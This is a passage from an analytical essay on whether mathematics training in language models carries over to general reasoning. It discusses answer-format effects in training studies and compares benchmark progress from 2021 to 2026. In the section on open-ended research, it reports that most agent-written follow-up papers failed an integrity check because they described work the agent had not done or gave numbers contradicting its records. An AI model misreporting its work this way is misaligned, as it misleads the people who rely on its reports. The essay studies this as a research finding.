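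This is fairly strong evidence that skills such as checking can transfer between subjects. But the stronger model that wrote the puzzle solutions may have learned its habits partly from mathematics, so mathematics may have had an indirect influence.

### Reasoning better or answering in the right form

A program that marks tests has to find the answer in a model's output, so if it expects a letter and the model writes an essay, it marks the answer wrong. A base model hasn't been trained to take tests, so it may lose many points this way. Training on mathematics can teach it to finish with one clear answer, which will raise its scores in every subject even if its reasoning hasn't changed. Some RL methods reward this directly. Those used to train Zhou and colleagues' RL models penalise answers that aren't in the required format.

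Answer format can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a model would get 60% of science questions right, but the grading program can read only 71% of its answers. Its score is 0.71 × 0.60, or 43%. If training raises the share of readable answers to 96%, the score becomes 58%. These scores almost exactly match those of Huan and colleagues' base and RL models on the science test, so the scores alone can't show whether format explains the gain.

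Several scores are so low that poor reasoning can't be the main cause:

- **Planning:** Qwen's base model scored 10.7% on Huan and colleagues' multiple-choice planning questions. Guessing would score 20% even with five options. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 54.3% before any training. Putting that starting score into the transferability index would cut it from 84 to 14.
- **Science:** the small Qwen model that Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics rose from 11% to 20% on questions with four options. It gained 9 points and was still below the 25% expected from guessing.
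- **False statements:** the test asks for a yes or a no, so a coin toss would get about half the answers right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both models scored 0.0% after SFT. A model can't be that bad at judging statements, but it can fail to give a plain yes or no.

Format effects therefore exaggerate how much mathematics training helps base models. They also exaggerate how much SFT makes models forget, since a model that deliberates instead of answering "yes" may still know the answer.

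Some gains and losses are harder to attribute to the form of the answers. LIMO started from a model that already followed instructions and scored 93% on a school science test, so it could answer questions in the expected form, but it still gained 18 points on logic-grid puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen a passage with the dates of *Arthur's Magazine*, a periodical of the 1840s, and the false claim that *First for Women* had started earlier. Both the base model and the version trained with RL on mathematics answered in the right form, but the base model rejected the claim and the trained version accepted it.

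Long solutions fall somewhere between the two explanations. Training on 817 problems probably didn't teach LIMO much new logic. More likely, it got the model to use abilities it already had, by working at greater length and checking its answers. This is better reasoning if reasoning is defined by what a system does, since the model now solves problems it used to get wrong, but it doesn't show that mathematics created a new ability. To help settle that question, researchers could give the untrained copy a few worked examples of the required format, and instructions to think at length, before comparing it with the trained one.

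### From small models to the strongest ones

In experiments on both people and models, particular habits carry over more clearly than any general ability. A-level pupils interpreted "if" more strictly, and LIMO learned to check its work. The models' losses in other skills are less familiar from the human studies, since a pupil who studies mathematics still talks, reads and writes emails, while a model trained only on mathematics gets no practice at anything else.

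The models in these studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may respond differently. Larger models seem to be harmed less. Huan and colleagues compared two versions of s1.1, trained in the same way on the same kind of data. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 40 points on following instructions, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 26.

Many of the large gains also came from base models that could barely complete the tests. A leading model already answers in the right form and writes long solutions, so mathematics training can't improve its scores much by teaching those skills. Any further transfer would have to come from something else and could be smaller.

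Most of the evidence also comes from the Qwen family, which responds very readily to mathematics training. When Cheng and colleagues added one model from another family, the effect changed direction on more than half of the other tests. A third family might not behave like either.

Developers normally train their models on other subjects along with mathematics, which avoids much of the forgetting. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic together, it did better at science and logic than the copies trained on those subjects alone, and only about two points worse at mathematics. A rise in a commercial model's mathematics score therefore usually follows training in many subjects, and outsiders without the model's weights can't separate the effects.

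## How progress in mathematics compared with progress elsewhere, 2021 to 2026

Developers of the strongest models rarely let outsiders run training experiments on them, but by the end of 2026 they had published five years of test scores. These scores are a rough natural experiment, meaning a comparison that no researcher set up. If a high mathematics score were a sign of general reasoning, the same models should have done well on quite different tests at about the same time.

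Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports an early score, and *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) describes how models saturated the test. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the annual AI Index, covers the International Mathematical Olympiad.

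Outside mathematics, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic published the latest score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced successors to Chollet's ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the latest scores on both ARC-AGI tests from ARC Prize, which runs them. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. Ben Wilson reported the latest round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

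| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55% (2021) | 98.6% (2025) | OpenAI; Strohmaier and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | Leading models hard to separate on MATH (November 2024) | Olympiad gold medal (2025) | QbitAI; Business Data Solutions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | QbitAI, the later figure from OpenAI |
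| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | *ARC-AGI-2*; ARC Prize |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Mazeika and colleagues; Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) | *ARC-AGI-3*; ARC Prize |
| Forecasting | Professionals 20 points per question ahead (spring 2025) | Professionals 0.26 points ahead, a statistical tie (May to August 2026) | Wilson |

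By November 2024, GSM8K scores barely distinguished the leading models. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was only about 5%. (Wolf gives 6.3%, which would be 3 of the 48 unpublished problems.) As of October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, and in March 2026 leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

### From competition problems to research

The school competitions that developers use as benchmarks are much harder than GSM8K. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rates the problems in three of them between 2 and 6 on a ten-point scale, which runs from easy word problems to the hardest question ever set in such a competition. FrontierMath was meant to remain difficult for AI for longer. When its first three tiers appeared in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought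 the hardest of these tiers might remain beyond AI for several years. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades.

AI models took fourteen months to solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026. On a revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Astra solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved.

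The revision makes the rise look somewhat steeper than it was. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the old answer key was wrong on all 19, even a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set, so part of the jump from 38% to 83% probably comes from the corrections. Models could also use ten times as many tokens from November 2025, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But faulty problems can't account for the whole rise, because removing them would have lifted the first scores to about 10% at most.

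OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, so contamination is a worry. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 it couldn't (55%). The difference could be luck, but contamination would produce the opposite pattern.

By September 2026, AI systems were also solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions two earlier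 results, a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. It also quotes Tao's warning that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody outside the companies knows the success rate.

Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, which could solve nearly every Tier 4 problem, solved only two of these, and the other four systems solved none. One difference between the two sets is that somebody had already found the answer to every Tier 4 problem.

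### High and low scores from the same model

The best scores on different tests often come from different models, so comparing only those scores can hide how uneven each model is. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.6% on GSM8K and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4.1 scored 96.8% on GSM8K and, according to Wolf, 0% on Tier 4. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is much harder than GSM8K, but in Anthropic's table it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects.

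Some of these low scores are better evidence than others that skill at school mathematics doesn't show general reasoning. Hardly anyone can solve a Tier 4 problem, including people who reason very well about other things, so GPT-4.1's 0% isn't surprising. The ARC-AGI-2 result is stronger evidence, because at least two people in a test group had solved each puzzle. o3 could do nearly all of GSM8K but almost none of these puzzles, even though the puzzles need no specialist knowledge. If its mathematics score had come from a general ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, it should have solved far more of them.

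In a later example, Business Data Solutions notes that the AI Index reported Gemini Deep Think's Olympiad gold alongside a best score of 50.1% on reading the time from an analog clock. Reading a clock depends on vision as well as reasoning, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning than the one with ARC-AGI-2.

Differences between leading models also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by field. Astra had the highest mathematics score on record, 170, but it scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

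### How long the gaps lasted

In November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%. Eight months earlier, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) had noted that models scored under 20% on that test but above 90% on many tests of knowledge, and had called breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal challenges". The gap had made it seem that models lacked a separate ability that progress on ordinary tests would not supply.

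Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. Its designers had expected that models would need many more moves than people even after learning to complete the games, so the scoring compares a model's move count on each level with the median for people who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. It scored 99.9% with that setup and 62.7% with the standard one, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Those medians come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

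The gaps did not close in a consistent order. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, took about two years to saturate, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* AI forecasters had almost caught up with the professionals by spring 2026, in the same half-year that 38% was a record score on Tier 4. So forecasting can't have required skill at research mathematics, although both may depend on some more general improvement.

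GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but by amounts that could not have been predicted from its mathematics score. It gained almost 15 points on Tier 4 mathematics problems. It also rose from 65.7% to 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, and from 60% to 69% on a test of business workflows run by Artificial Analysis (2026). On a long test of office work it gained about 90 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 63% of head-to-head comparisons, but the presentation of its work got worse. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy improved only modestly, but its hallucination rate, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, fell from 92% to 51%.

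### Judging research proposals

At least one gap was still open in November 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

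Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its score was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in a post whose title begins *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it in the same month that it reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

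The result may partly reflect one flaw in how models compare proposals. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models then give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers it. That might be easy to correct, and they think future models could close the gap.

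A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The test also measures only agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Still, the models did the same kind of judging as the researchers and agreed with the researchers' colleagues less often than the researchers did.

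### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Mathematics problems with a single correct answer are easy to verify, while deciding which question to study or when to abandon a failing idea is open-ended. A likely reason is that, in reinforcement learning, a program can reward a correct number much more reliably than a promising idea. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, mathematics scores increasingly overstate general progress.

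Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

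The agents' behaviour is more informative than the grades. They completed their initial exploration in a few hours, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When dozens of automated reviews rated the work as not good enough, they added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

Two larger tests from October 2026 fit this pattern. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to papers by scientists at American national laboratories, who set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems in mathematics and had thirty experts grade the solutions.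 The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. But only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative marks for their writing. In the same documents, the systems did much better at the mathematics, which has a right answer, than at citation and writing, which call for judgement.

The best reply is that these results show a gap but don't show that it is growing. To show growth, researchers have to measure open-ended work at least twice, and Kirgis and colleagues have measured it once, on two papers. Their graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with one repeat on GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have appeared since. A critic could have said much the same about freelance work in October 2025, when agents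 failed at over 97% of the projects.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, is a useful comparison because people judge the results and it has scores from two dates. In October 2025 the best scores were 13% on Tier 4 mathematics problems and 2.5% on freelance projects. By autumn 2026 they were 97.6% and 41.3%. The gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 56, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. But the freelance score grew more than sixteenfold while the mathematics score grew seven or eightfold, which supports the reply. Freelance projects are also less open-ended than research because they come with a brief.

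Checkability may also not be what separates the tasks models do well from those they do badly, because models have trouble with tasks that need a new idea whether or not a program can check the result. A computer can completely verify a proof of an Erdős conjecture, but the best model solved only 3% of these conjectures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents hadn't seen. Success was measured by performance, but the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement in the paper. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind.

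Kapoor and colleagues therefore have good evidence for saying that models do much worse at open-ended research than at mathematics with known answers. It is less certain whether the gap is growing. The *TASTE* rerun showed no improvement over three months, but that is a short period, and the test was small.

### Why the order of events doesn't show the cause

Percentages on different tests have no common scale, so 40% on freelance projects can't be equated with 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Whether mathematics is "ahead" therefore depends on which problems the test designers chose. Designers also tend to build new tests around what current models can't do. Epoch AI created FrontierMath because older benchmarks were saturating, and a test made for that purpose will almost always begin with low scores. The recorded gaps partly reflect what researchers found interesting to measure.

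Testing conditions also vary. With its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 96.7% with the adapted one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores gathered from outside sources generally don't come from the same setup for every model. This matters most for small differences in score, and most of the rises in the table are too large to be explained by differences in setup.

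Even perfectly measured scores wouldn't show whether progress in mathematics caused the later progress elsewhere. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which could affect many skills at once. Developers also trained their models on code, office work and computer use during the same years. A company might work on mathematics first because answers are easy to mark, and on freelance tasks later because customers will pay for them. Scores would then rise in that order even if neither skill had helped the other.
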